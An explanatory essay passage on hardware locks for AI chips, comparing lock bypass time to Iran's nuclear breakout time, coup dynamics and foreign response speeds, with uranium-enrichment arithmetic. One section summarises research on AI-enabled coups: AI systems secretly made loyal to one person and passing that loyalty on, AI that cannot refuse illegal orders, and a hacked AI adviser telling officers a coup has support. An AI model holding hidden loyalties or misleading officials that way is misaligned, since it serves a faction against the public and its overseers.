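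Ukraine is a better guide to a state that ends up with governed chips through a political break, such as leaving the alliance that installed them. Like Ukraine, that state might care more about money and recognition than about the chips. Keyholders could offer to buy the chips back in instalments, as Russia and the United States did with the warheads. At the price assumed earlier, the chips in the example would cost the keyholders $3 billion. A president who needed the chips to stay in power would probably turn the offer down.

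## What did a year of breakout time buy with Iran?

Governments bargained directly over Iran's breakout time, whereas estimates of how long the locks would hold were not central in Ukraine's case. Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. In the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration's main argument for the deal was that it would raise Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

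### How the calculation works

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units, or SWU. Leaving out the time to prepare the machines,

breakout time ≈ (work for one bomb − work already done on the stockpile) / yearly output of the centrifuges.

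The work comes from a standard formula:

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The usual assumption is that one bomb takes the IAEA's significant quantity, which is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, contained in about 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that much enriched uranium from natural uranium takes about 4,700 SWU if the waste contains 0.4% uranium-235.

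The deal let Iran run 5,060 IR-1s, its first-generation centrifuges. Richard Nephew, a former member of the American negotiating team, estimated in Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* that each produced about one SWU a year on average. At that rate, they would take about 11 months to produce 4,700 SWU.

Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. By the same formula, that stock represents about 800 SWU of work already done, which cuts the breakout time to about nine months. Breakages, wasted material and the time needed to reconfigure the machines could plausibly account for the rest of the official one-year figure.

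Stockpiles matter so much because most of the work comes early. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, reaching 4% means removing about 825 of the other atoms. Getting from there to 20% means removing another 140, and getting from 20% to 90% only 27 more. The table shows the enrichment time for 5,060 IR-1s:

| Iran starts with | Bomb needs | Work left | Time |
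|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium only | 27.8 kg at 90% | 4,700 SWU | 11 months |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 27.8 kg at 90% | 3,900 SWU | 9 months |
| 1,100 kg of gas at 3.67% | 27.8 kg at 90% | 1,800 SWU | 4 months |
| Enough uranium at 20% for one bomb | 27.8 kg at 90% | 490 SWU | 5 weeks |
| Enough uranium at 60% for one bomb | 27.8 kg at 90% | 120 SWU | 9 days |
| 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | 13 kg at 90% | 1,400 SWU | 3 months |

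Real centrifuges would perform somewhat worse than the formula predicts. But for the same 5,060 machines, the formula can give a breakout time of 11 months or nine days, depending on what uranium Iran has stored.

### Why negotiators wanted a year

Before an interim agreement in 2013, Iran was running more than 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had nearly enough 20% enriched uranium for a bomb. The Arms Control Association, in *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), describes the 12-month breakout time under the 2015 deal as a buffer giving other countries time to respond. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, feared that if breakout time were too short, military force would be the only response left. A year would leave time for diplomacy or sanctions to work first.

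The White House also needed a one-year figure to sell the deal to Congress and allies, according to Gary Samore, who had been Obama's coordinator for arms control. A 2015 critique from FPRI, an American foreign-policy think tank, quotes him.

### Kuperman's three months

Alan Kuperman of the University of Texas accepted the arithmetic but not the inputs. In the Belfer Center's *Misleading Spin on Centrifuges*, published eight days before the deal was final, he cut the year to three months in three steps:

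1. Iran could build a bomb with 13 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium instead of 27. That halves the time to six months.
2. Iran held more than 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, mostly in solid form. Turning a sixth of it back into gas would cut the time by a third, to four months.
3. Iran would keep about 14,000 spare centrifuges, including 1,000 of a more powerful model. Reinstalling those 1,000 first would save another month.

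Nephew's best reply was that Iran could not start using all its spare machines on the first day of a breakout. In the two years to November 2013, Iran installed about 11,000 centrifuges, or some 460 a month, and carelessly installed centrifuges tend to break. If Iran added IR-1s at that rate during a breakout, the nine months in the table would fall to about seven. Adding the more powerful machines would shorten it further, so Kuperman was right that the spares mattered.

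Nephew also argued that inspectors would quickly notice thousands of extra machines. That doesn't address Kuperman's scenario, in which a state throws the inspectors out and works in the open. Nephew thought destroying the spares would have been worse, because Iran would then have demanded factories to make replacements for broken machines, and those factories could have hidden production for a secret plant.

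The final text mostly supported Nephew's position on the 20% uranium. Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off* reports that the 300-kilogram cap covered enriched uranium "in any form". Nobody could settle how much uranium a bomb would need. Kuperman's figure of 13 kilograms came from a study's estimate for a bomb-maker with low technical skill. Nephew thought a country risking so much on its first bomb would use more material to be sure it worked.

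FPRI was sceptical of storing the spares at all. North Korea was the only country to have tried "disablement", in which technicians make equipment slow to restart without destroying it, and it reversed many of the steps faster than expected. Albright's institute couldn't find a way to disable Iran's centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo.

### What the number left out

The International Crisis Group estimated in *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) that once Iran had enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, it would need another 6 to 18 months to turn the uranium gas into metal, build the explosive device and fit it to a missile. An Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 estimated that Iran would need six months to produce the material but two years to produce a bomb. A single untested bomb would also be a poor deterrent. The security researcher Jim Walsh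 pointed out in *Jim Walsh on Iran Negotiations for Reuters Blog* (2014) that requiring even two bombs' worth of material doubles the breakout time.

However, these extra months are less useful to responders than they look. Enrichment takes place in large halls that inspectors can visit and aircraft can hit, but the finished material for one bomb would fit in a car, and the Arms Control Association accepts that Iran could hide the work that follows enrichment more easily. So breakout time is a reasonable measure of how long responders have while they still know where the material is.

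Breakout time measures only the open route, though, so the twelve months at Natanz was not an estimate of how long Iran would need at a secret plant. The International Crisis Group thought Iran would be more likely to "sneak out" through such a plant, as most states that wanted a bomb had tried to do. Iran had built both of its known enrichment plants, at Natanz and Fordow, in secret.

Several critics therefore cared more about inspections than about centrifuges. Laicie Heeley and Robert Gard argued in *Iran Negotiations Cannot Be Based on "Breakout" Alone* (2014) that with good inspections, other countries would learn of a dash for a bomb almost at once, and that the United States could then react within weeks if it had plans ready. The International Crisis Group thought air strikes could begin within days, and saw little practical difference between 6, 12 and 24 months of breakout time.

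FPRI opposed the deal that Heeley and Gard hoped for, but it agreed with them about the strikes. It doubted that diplomacy could work once Iran had begun a dash, and suggested that the prospect of an immediate attack might deter Iran better than a year of bargaining. A full year was therefore more useful than a few months only if sanctions or talks could have turned Iran back midway, since a few months would have been enough for bombing.

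### The year disappears

Iran never rushed to build a bomb, as negotiators had planned for. The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, while Iran was keeping to the limits. In January 2019, the American intelligence chief still estimated the breakout time at about a year.

Iran began exceeding the limits in May 2019, and told the IAEA in advance each time. By June 2020, it had more than 1,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, and estimates of its breakout time had fallen to three to six months. In April 2021, it began enriching to 60%. A Pentagon official told Congress in February 2023 that breakout would take about 12 days, and in July 2024 US Secretary of State Antony Blinken put it at one or two weeks.

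FPRI had warned in 2015 of a "creepout", in which Iran would blame a delayed shipment or a broken plant while its stockpile grew. Iran instead exceeded the deal's limits openly. It said it was pressing the other parties to lift sanctions and would return to the limits if they did. Each step was reversible and too small to start a war over. Over about five years, Iran used up nearly all of the deal's year of breakout time, and nobody ever had to decide whether a breakout had begun.

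The short breakout time did not lead to a bomb either. For more than two years, Iran could have made the material for one in a couple of weeks, and there is no public evidence that it tried. The International Crisis Group had made the same point about the years before the deal, when breakout time was under six months. Breakout time measures a state's capability, but Iran's leaders also had to consider what would happen to them if they used it.

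### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States joined on 22 June, striking Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The fighting stopped two days later.

*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times (2026), gives American estimates of the strikes' effect. Before the strikes, Iran would have needed three to six months to produce the material and build a bomb. Afterwards, it would have needed nine months to a year, so the bombing added about six months. The 2015 deal had added nine or ten months to the time needed for the material alone, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. But the deal came with inspectors, and after the strikes Iran shut them out of the bombed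 sites.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records another strike on Natanz on 21 March and a ceasefire in April. After two months, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb hadn't changed, partly because the United States had aimed most of its strikes at non-nuclear targets and partly because few nuclear targets remained that bombs could safely destroy. The two governments signed a memorandum in June, but fighting resumed in July and talks stalled. By early December, CBS News' *Live Updates* was reporting an American naval blockade of Iran, and President Trump had said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

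### What anyone knows about the uranium

*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times, describes the IAEA's confidential findings of 13 November 2026. Inspectors can't confirm the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, or of nearly 8,600 kilograms enriched to lower levels. The IAEA says the 60% uranium would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. It can't rule out that Iran has diverted the material to weapons work.

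The IAEA believes about half of the 60% uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June 2026 that most people thought the stockpile hadn't moved. According to *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026), CNN reported that month that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances. This makes the uranium harder for anyone to remove, including Iran.

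Isfahan may also have an enrichment plant that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and the IAEA planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Albright's institute can't rule out a nuclear purpose for another site, which has been under rapid construction since late 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility*.

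Before June 2025, inspectors were at Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. A dash could have succeeded in a week or two, but responders would probably have learned of it within days. The strikes that month probably increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb, but they also removed much of the detection that made delay useful, so the outside world might not notice when Iran started.

### Was time ever what limited action?

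Israel attacked within a day of the IAEA board's finding, and the United States attacked nine days later. Both had clearly prepared, as Heeley and Gard had assumed they would. If a few days of warning was enough for a strike, lack of time can't explain why neither country bombed the enrichment plants between 2021 and early 2025, when the breakout time was already short. Their leaders weighed the risk of a wider war, hoped for a new agreement or doubted that bombing would work.

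The diplomatic route was much slower. After finding a violation in June 2025, the IAEA's board was supposed to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement with the United States, France and Germany, says the board delayed this to give Iran more chances to cooperate. The board made the referral in September 2026, 15 months after the finding. A year of breakout time would have run out by then, although the board might have moved faster if Iran had been openly racing for a bomb.

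The time available also affects a government's will to act, so the two are hard to separate. A leader who is told that Iran is a year away has good reason to wait, but may feel forced to choose if told it is a week away. The long breakout time may have helped keep the peace in 2016 and 2017 by making an attack seem unnecessary. It may equally have let governments postpone decisions they would have had to make anyway. Since Iran never tried to break out while the limits were in force, nobody knows how governments would have used the year.

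### North Korea had almost four years

North Korea did break out. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of December 2002 and announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It had about 8,000 used fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, from which it could extract plutonium for several bombs. Other governments knew where the rods were.

The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. China, Russia, Japan, the United States and the two Koreas began talks that August, and North Korea agreed in principle in 2005 to give up its weapons. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the programme in July 2006, after North Korea tested missiles. North Korea tested its first bomb on 9 October 2006, 45 months after it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the Council imposed much broader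 sanctions five days later.

A longer delay would probably not have helped much with North Korea. An attack on Yongbyon could have started a war in which North Korean artillery shelled Seoul. The United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and Walsh notes that China protected North Korea in a way that nobody protected Iran. American intelligence also thought North Korea might already have had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, in which case the time to stop it had passed years earlier. Walsh calls North Korea the only country to have broken out. Its case is discouraging, but Iran had no neighbour like China and no city like Seoul within easy range.

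### What would be the breakout time of governed chips?

Bypass time is the obvious counterpart, but it corresponds only to getting the centrifuges running. Breakout time also includes the work the machines then have to do. For a government that wants to train a new model, a closer equivalent would be

time to capability ≈ bypass time + (computing needed − computing already done) / daily output of the unlocked chips.

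Suppose the training would take 100,000 chips 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. A government that has unlocked only 20,000 chips needs 450 days on top of the bypass time. If it has captured a two-thirds-trained copy of the model, it needs 150 days. If it has captured a finished model, it can use it as soon as enough chips are running.

A trained model is therefore like a stock of 60% uranium, because most of the work has already been done. Keyholders who estimated the delay from the locks alone would make the same mistake as someone who counted Iran's centrifuges but ignored its stockpile. Models are also harder to cap than uranium, which inspectors can weigh and ship abroad.

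The inputs to a breakout estimate for chips would be even less certain than the ones Kuperman disputed. Inspectors had watched IR-1 centrifuges run for years, and the United States reportedly had its own set to test its assumptions on. No lock for governed chips has a comparable record. Keyholders could pay several independent teams to attack the locks, then publish the range of times the attacks took, including the shortest. A single official figure of "sixty days" would lead to the same argument as Obama's twelve months, and someone would probably argue that the real figure was much shorter, perhaps fifteen days.

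The slow erosion after 2019 could happen with chips too. A government might ask for longer licences because of network faults, then for a larger allowance, then for an exemption for its weather service, and each request might seem too minor to refuse. But governed chips have an advantage, because they stop working unless the government keeps getting signatures. Iran had to keep giving up uranium to stay under the stockpile cap, so it could shorten its breakout time simply by stopping.

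Some of the deal's defenders were reassured that Iran would need extra months after making weapons-grade material to build a usable bomb. There may be no similar delay with chips, because a faction can use captured models while the licence is still valid.

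## Do coups leave time for officials and soldiers to defect?

A faction that seizes power at home has more to fear from its own officials and soldiers than from foreign governments. Officials and soldiers work inside the ministries and barracks, where they can refuse orders, leak plans or arrest the plotters. A lock on AI chips might give them more time to do so. But coups usually succeed or fail within days, and the lock in the earlier example lasts 60 days. The extra time helps only if people inside the country can still remove the plotters after the first week.

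### Officers join the side they expect to win

Naunihal Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, spent hundreds of hours interviewing people about coup attempts in Ghana for his book *Seizing Power* (2014). He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Officers want to avoid being on the losing side or starting a civil war, so each tries to guess what the others will do.

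Suppose a colonel would prefer the government to survive. He values that at 2, a successful coup at 1, and ending up on a different side from the rest of the army at 0. If he thinks there is a probability p that the others will back the coup, he expects p × 1 from joining it and (1 − p) × 2 from resisting it. He joins if

p > 2/3.

A broadcast that raises his estimate of p from 0.5 to 0.7 would lead him to join a coup he still dislikes. The broadcast works best if he knows the other officers heard it too, because they are all making the same calculation.

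Singh said in Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022) that officers sometimes describe backing the side that was starting to win, even though they preferred the other, because they feared bloodshed. Plotters therefore try to seize the radio and television stations early. Singh thinks they should use them to claim that they have already won, rather than spend time explaining why they deserve to win.

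If Singh is right, delay helps mainly while officers are still unsure who will win. Once nearly everyone believes the plotters have won, another month may just give the remaining doubters time to comply.

### Success by rank

Singh counted 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, of which 238 succeeded. He classed an attempt as successful if the plotters displaced the government for at least a week (quoted in Anderson, 2016, *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*). He compared attempts led by generals, middle-ranking officers (majors to colonels) and more junior soldiers, and found that higher-ranking plotters were more likely to succeed.

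Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, later sorted 477 attempts from 1950 to 2017 by whether the leaders belonged to the political elite:

| Who led the coup | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Officers in the political elite, such as service chiefs | 191 | 76% |
| All other officers | 286 | 29% |
| All officers | 477 | 48% |

Singh's explanation is that other officers are more likely to believe a general who says the army is behind him. In a review of Singh's book, *Seizing Power*, Sutton (2016) points out that a general may simply control more troops. The numbers are consistent with both explanations. The Soviet coup of 1991 is better evidence for Singh's, because its leaders had much more force than their opponents and still lost.

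Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, objects that seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and that Singh underrates ideology. Orbach's example is the revolt of February 1936, when junior officers occupied much of central Tokyo and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. The example limits Singh's theory more than it refutes it, because the emperor's order also let every officer know which side the others would take.

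### Leaders who seize more power

A head of government is the person most likely to be able to send troops into a data centre without first overthrowing anyone. Using those troops to seize extra power illegally would be a self-coup. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith 2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022. Roughly three-quarters of self-coup attempts since 1946 took place in autocracies. But John Chin and Joseph Wright, who study coups, write in Asia Times that a third of attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1946 came in the past decade.

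The success rate of self-coups depends on how they are defined, because a leader can weaken courts and parliaments so gradually that no single act counts as an attempt. Goldsmith includes only sudden and illegal power grabs. The 76% success rate for officers in the political elite may be a rough guide, since a president also starts with authority over the army. But a president can fail very quickly if the army doesn't cooperate.

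### Four attempts that failed within three days

On the afternoon of 18 August 1991, Soviet officials who opposed Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms cut off the telephones at his holiday home in Crimea. At about 6 the next morning, state radio announced that an emergency committee had taken over. The committee included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but it had failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. Around midday he climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament and called the takeover illegal. State television news showed the speech that evening, and some tank crews moved to defend the building.

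The plotters planned to storm the parliament two nights later. By then, officers had seen the crowds outside and a press conference at which the committee's nominal leader couldn't keep his hands still. Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, head of the air force, urged the defence minister to withdraw. Members of the KGB's special forces were unwilling to attack. According to Orbach, Singh thinks Yeltsin's side won by spreading exaggerated reports of desertions until the plotters no longer believed their troops would obey. They called off the assault, and the defence minister ordered the troops out on the morning of 21 August, about 50 hours after the announcement.

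In Turkey in July 2016, an officer revealed a coup plot the afternoon before it was due to start, and the plotters moved it forward from 3 a.m. to the evening. Soldiers closed the Bosphorus bridges at about 10 p.m., when most people were still awake. Within about an hour, the prime minister said on television that part of the army was attempting a coup. Just after midnight, the plotters made a newsreader at the state broadcaster announce that they had taken control. But President Erdoğan soon appeared on another channel by phone and called people into the streets.

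The commander of the First Army in Istanbul also rejected the coup that night, and the soldiers on the bridge surrendered at around 7 a.m. By the general staff's count, only about 1.5% of the armed forces took part, so the plotters failed mainly because most officers never joined. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, a review for The Strategy Bridge, the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz treats Turkey as a counterexample to Singh because the plotters did capture major broadcasters. This is a good objection to relying on one television station, but officers may still have been choosing the likely winner, with better information than the plotters wanted them to have.

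The attempted coup by Peru's president, Pedro Castillo, lasted about two hours. At around 11.40 a.m. on 7 December 2022, he announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, which was due to vote shortly on removing him, and would rule by decree. Several ministers resigned within the hour. The armed forces and police jointly refused to support him, and Congress voted 101 to 6 to remove him. His own police escort arrested him on the way to the Mexican embassy. Castillo had not secured the army's support beforehand, so people could quickly tell who would win.

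South Korea came closer to losing its legislature. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10.27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and the military command then banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. Special forces arrived at the assembly by helicopter at about 11.50. By 1 a.m., 190 of its 300 members had got inside, some by climbing the fence, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30.

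38 North's *K-Coup and its Limits* (2025) stresses that the assembly met before troops could stop it. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* gives more credit to the soldiers' restraint. The two explanations are hard to separate, because some soldiers moved slowly, which gave legislators time to get in, and the vote then gave the soldiers a lawful reason to leave. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defence Command testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge leading to the assembly.

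### Courts took longer than the lock would

The assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, which suspended him from office, but the Constitutional Court didn't remove him until 4 April 2025. That was 122 days after he declared martial law, or about twice the bypass time in the example. In February 2026, a criminal court sentenced him to life in prison for rebellion, and he appealed. AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) reports the court's finding that he had sought to hold unchecked power for a "considerable" time.

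In July 2026, the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon. His offences included falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest, according to ICTJ's *South Korea's Supreme Court Upholds Prison Sentence for Yoon* (2026).

Yoon's guards are perhaps the best example of people changing sides over days instead of hours. On 3 January 2025, about 200 guards and soldiers blocked investigators from arresting Yoon, and the investigators gave up after more than five hours. Over the next twelve days, police questioned the guards' commanders, and the guards' chief resigned. When the investigators returned with a much larger police force on 15 January, most of the guards stood aside. The delay gave them time to see that they could go to prison for obeying. But Yoon had already lost his powers, so the police and prosecutors could pressure his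 guards. A leader who controlled the police could have used those twelve days to pressure the investigators.

### Two leaders who used the time

Alberto Fujimori, an earlier president of Peru, was much more successful than Castillo. On the night of 5 April 1992 he announced that he was dissolving Congress, and troops surrounded its building and the main courthouse. The heads of the armed forces backed him. Members of Congress met elsewhere and swore in one of Fujimori's vice-presidents as a rival president on 21 April, but the army ignored them.

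The intervening weeks had helped Fujimori more than his opponents. He had dismissed 13 Supreme Court judges, and polls showed that most Peruvians supported him. That September, police captured the leader of the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency that had terrorised the country. Some officers tried and failed to overthrow Fujimori in November. Voters narrowly approved a new constitution in 1993 and, according to TheCollector's *The Rise of the Autogolpe and Why These Inside Coups Succeed*, re-elected him in 1995.

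In Tunisia, President Kais Saied dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament on 25 July 2021, at first for 30 days. Soldiers blocked parliament's gates when its speaker tried to enter. Many Tunisians were tired of parliament and celebrated in the streets. Saied extended the suspension in August, began ruling by decree in September, and replaced the council that oversees judges the following February. Legislators held an online session in March 2022 and voted to cancel his decrees. He dissolved parliament the same day. In June he dismissed 57 judges, and in July voters approved a new constitution on a turnout of about 30%.

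The Tunisian parliament voted eight months after Saied suspended it, whereas the South Korean assembly voted after about two and a half hours. Saied and Fujimori, who both succeeded, had soldiers keeping the legislature out of its building from the start and had considerable public support. Their opponents had plenty of time but no way to make soldiers expect the leader to lose. Foreign pressure led Fujimori to hold elections sooner than he wanted, but it didn't restore the old Congress.

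### Replacing the people who might refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that future plotters may need fewer people. Even a dictator now depends on soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a leader who controlled the systems would no longer have to persuade anyone.

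They describe three ways in which this could happen:

- A president might openly insist that AI systems in the army and government put presidential orders first. An official who thought an order was illegal could no longer stop it by refusing.
- The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to later ones, including some that the army buys.
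- A few people might have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

The plotters wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out. AI could also affect the guesswork Singh describes. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers use, so that it tells all of those officers the coup already has broad support. In the colonel's case, this could push p above two-thirds without anyone seizing a television station.

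The argument assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in these fields, and much of it also assumes that armies and governments have already adopted such systems. Davidson and colleagues accept that armies would be cautious but think a crisis or competition with a rival could overcome that caution. The same pressures could lead officials to accept an AI system that can't reliably refuse illegal orders. The argument is weaker for a faction that comes to power before the army has automated much, because capturing a data centre doesn't give the faction robot soldiers.

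### What a lock could do in the first hours

A lock on the chips matters in the first hours of a coup only if the plotters need the chips to succeed in those hours. None of the six leaders or groups described here needed them. A future plotter might want AI to fake broadcasts or find disloyal officers, but even that might need only a small number of chips, and drones that carry their own processors may not depend on a data centre.

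The operating licence also gives the plotters a head start. If a coup begins at a random point in a weekly licence period, the chance that the licence expires during the attempt is its length divided by 168 hours:

| Attempt | Approximate length | Chance that a weekly licence would expire |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1991 | 50 hours | 30% |
| Turkey, 2016 | 9 hours | 5% |
| South Korea, 2024 | 6 hours | 4% |
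| Peru, 2022 | 2 hours | 1% |

Plotters who struck just after a renewal would reduce all four chances to zero. Hourly licences would stop the chips much sooner, but any long network fault would also stop legitimate work.

A defector inside the data centre could do more, because the chips lose their remaining allowance when they lose power. If a technician could reach the switch and cut the power during the first night, the plotters could restore it in minutes, but getting the new signatures they needed would take much longer. Without the lock, they could use the chips again once the power was back.

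### What a lock could do in the following weeks

Consolidation takes longer and requires more people. The new rulers have to collect taxes, watch their opponents, respond to strikes and decide which officials to trust. Forethought expects advanced AI to help with all of this, for example by replacing striking workers or enforcing laws selectively against opponents. With weekly licences, the new rulers would lack most of the captured computing power for the 53 days calculated earlier, so during that time they would still need human officials, who could refuse to cooperate.

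Depending on officials didn't stop Fujimori or Saied, because their officials mostly cooperated. A lock would preserve the check that soldiers and civil servants now provide, but it wouldn't make them more willing to refuse orders.

The rulers could use those weeks to purge opponents, promote loyal officers, pay the others more and find a judge to approve the seizure. Turkey's government suspended more than 2,700 judges the day after the 2016 coup failed, and went on to dismiss over 100,000 public employees. It had survived a coup rather than carried one out, but the speed of its purge suggests that a usurper might also move quickly.

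A simple model shows when more time helps. Suppose a seizure collapses once 40% of key officials refuse to cooperate. All of them start out undecided. Each week, some of those still undecided refuse, while the ruler wins over or replaces others:

| Undecided officials who refuse each week | Undecided officials the ruler secures each week | Share who eventually refuse | Time until 40% refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
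| 10% | 5% | 67% | 6 weeks |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 16 weeks |
| 5% | 10% | 33% | Never |

These rates are invented. With the rates in the top row, 53 days is enough for the seizure to collapse. In the middle row, the lock would have to hold for months. In the bottom row, no lock would hold for long enough, because the ruler secures officials twice as fast as they refuse.

Real officials wouldn't decide at steady, independent rates. If Singh is right, one general's public refusal or support could lead dozens of others to do the same. The state of the chips could also change who officials expect to win. A leader might lose some supporters while a data centre sat idle. But if his engineers announced that they would have it running in 60 days, and officials believed them, some would probably conclude that he was going to win and cooperate immediately.

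## How fast do other states act?

If officials and soldiers leave a seizer in place, foreign governments may still have most of the 60-day bypass time to act. They usually condemn a seizure within a day or two and sometimes impose harsh sanctions within a week. Undoing the seizure has usually taken much longer, when it has happened at all.

### Five seizures, day by day

Day 0 is the day of the seizure. For the Gambia, it is the day President Yahya Jammeh announced that he would not accept his election loss.

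| Seizure | First condemnation | First sanction | First measure that materially hurt | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq invades Kuwait, 2 August 1990 | Day 0 | Day 0 (US), day 4 (UN) | Day 4: UN trade embargo | Day 210: ceasefire after a war |
| Russia occupies Crimea, 27 February 2014 | Day 2 | Day 18 | Day 139: US limits on lending to large Russian companies | None |
| Jammeh refuses to leave, 9 December 2016 | By day 1 | None before troops entered | Day 41: Senegalese troops enter | Day 43: Jammeh leaves |
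| Russia invades Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Day 0 | Before day 0 | Day 4: bans on dealing with Russia's central bank | Partial: Russian troops leave the Kyiv region by day 37 |
| Soldiers overthrow Niger's president, 26 July 2023 | Day 0 | Day 3 | Day 4: neighbours close borders and freeze assets | None |

Deciding which measure first "materially hurt" takes some judgement. But in Kuwait, Ukraine and Niger, severe economic measures began on day 4, and they didn't reverse any of the three seizures. An army drove Iraq out of Kuwait, and Jammeh left the Gambia because troops were coming to remove him. Russian troops left the Kyiv region mainly because Ukrainians fought them, partly with weapons from other countries.

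The response time for governed chips is therefore closer to the last column than to the others. If everyone knew about a seizure on day 0 and the bypass took 60 days, a response as fast as the one in the Gambia would come 17 days before the bypass was finished. A response as slow as the air war against Iraq, which began on day 168, would come 108 days after it.

### Ready on day 42, at war on day 168

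The United States was unusually well prepared for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Gulf War* (2001) records that American commanders spent part of July 1990 rehearsing the defence of Saudi Arabia against "a country to the north". They also had a plan for moving troops to the region that would take three to four months. Saudi Arabia invited American forces in on day 4, and the first fighters arrived on day 6. By day 18, the American air commander thought he had enough forces to defend Saudi Arabia.

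Forty-two days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a general told his superiors that the air force could start bombing within 24 hours. The bombing began 126 days later. Some of the delay was due to transport, but much of it was political. President Bush wanted enough ground troops to retake Kuwait, along with the support of the United Nations and Congress. The UN Security Council authorised force on day 119 but gave Iraq until 15 January 1991 to leave, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *UN Resolutions*.

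In the Gambia, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) also waited for a date. It prepared troops to enter when Jammeh's term ended on 19 January 2017. His elected successor, Adama Barrow, took the oath that day in neighbouring Senegal and asked for help, and the troops crossed the border that evening. They could probably have entered sooner, but with a weaker legal case.

So governments facing a 60-day deadline might move faster than these cases suggest, or they might let the deadline pass. ECOWAS gave the soldiers in Niger a week to restore the president or face possible force, but it sent no troops when the week ended.

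### What made some reactions faster

One person can act faster than a committee. In *Executive Order 12722* (Bush, 1990), the president froze Iraq's assets and banned most trade with it. The order took effect at 5 a.m. Washington time, according to a letter in the George H.W. Bush Presidential Library. That was about half a day after Iraq began its invasion of Kuwait. The European Community agreed on sanctions two days after the invasion, and the Security Council did so after four.

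Russia's seizure of Crimea was harder to recognise, because the soldiers wore no insignia and Vladimir Putin at first denied that they were Russian. The first asset freezes came on 17 March 2014, when the EU targeted 21 officials and the US targeted 11 (Gutterman and Grojec, 2018, *A Timeline Of All Russia-Related Sanctions*). Russia annexed Crimea the next day. Euronews (2014) reports that members of the Russian parliament volunteered to join the EU's list.

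The EU didn't restrict whole sectors of the Russian economy until the end of July 2014, after separatists had shot down an airliner and killed nearly 300 people. It did less when Russia went to war with Georgia in 2008. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Sanctions timeline* (2022) records only statements of concern and a pause in negotiations that year.

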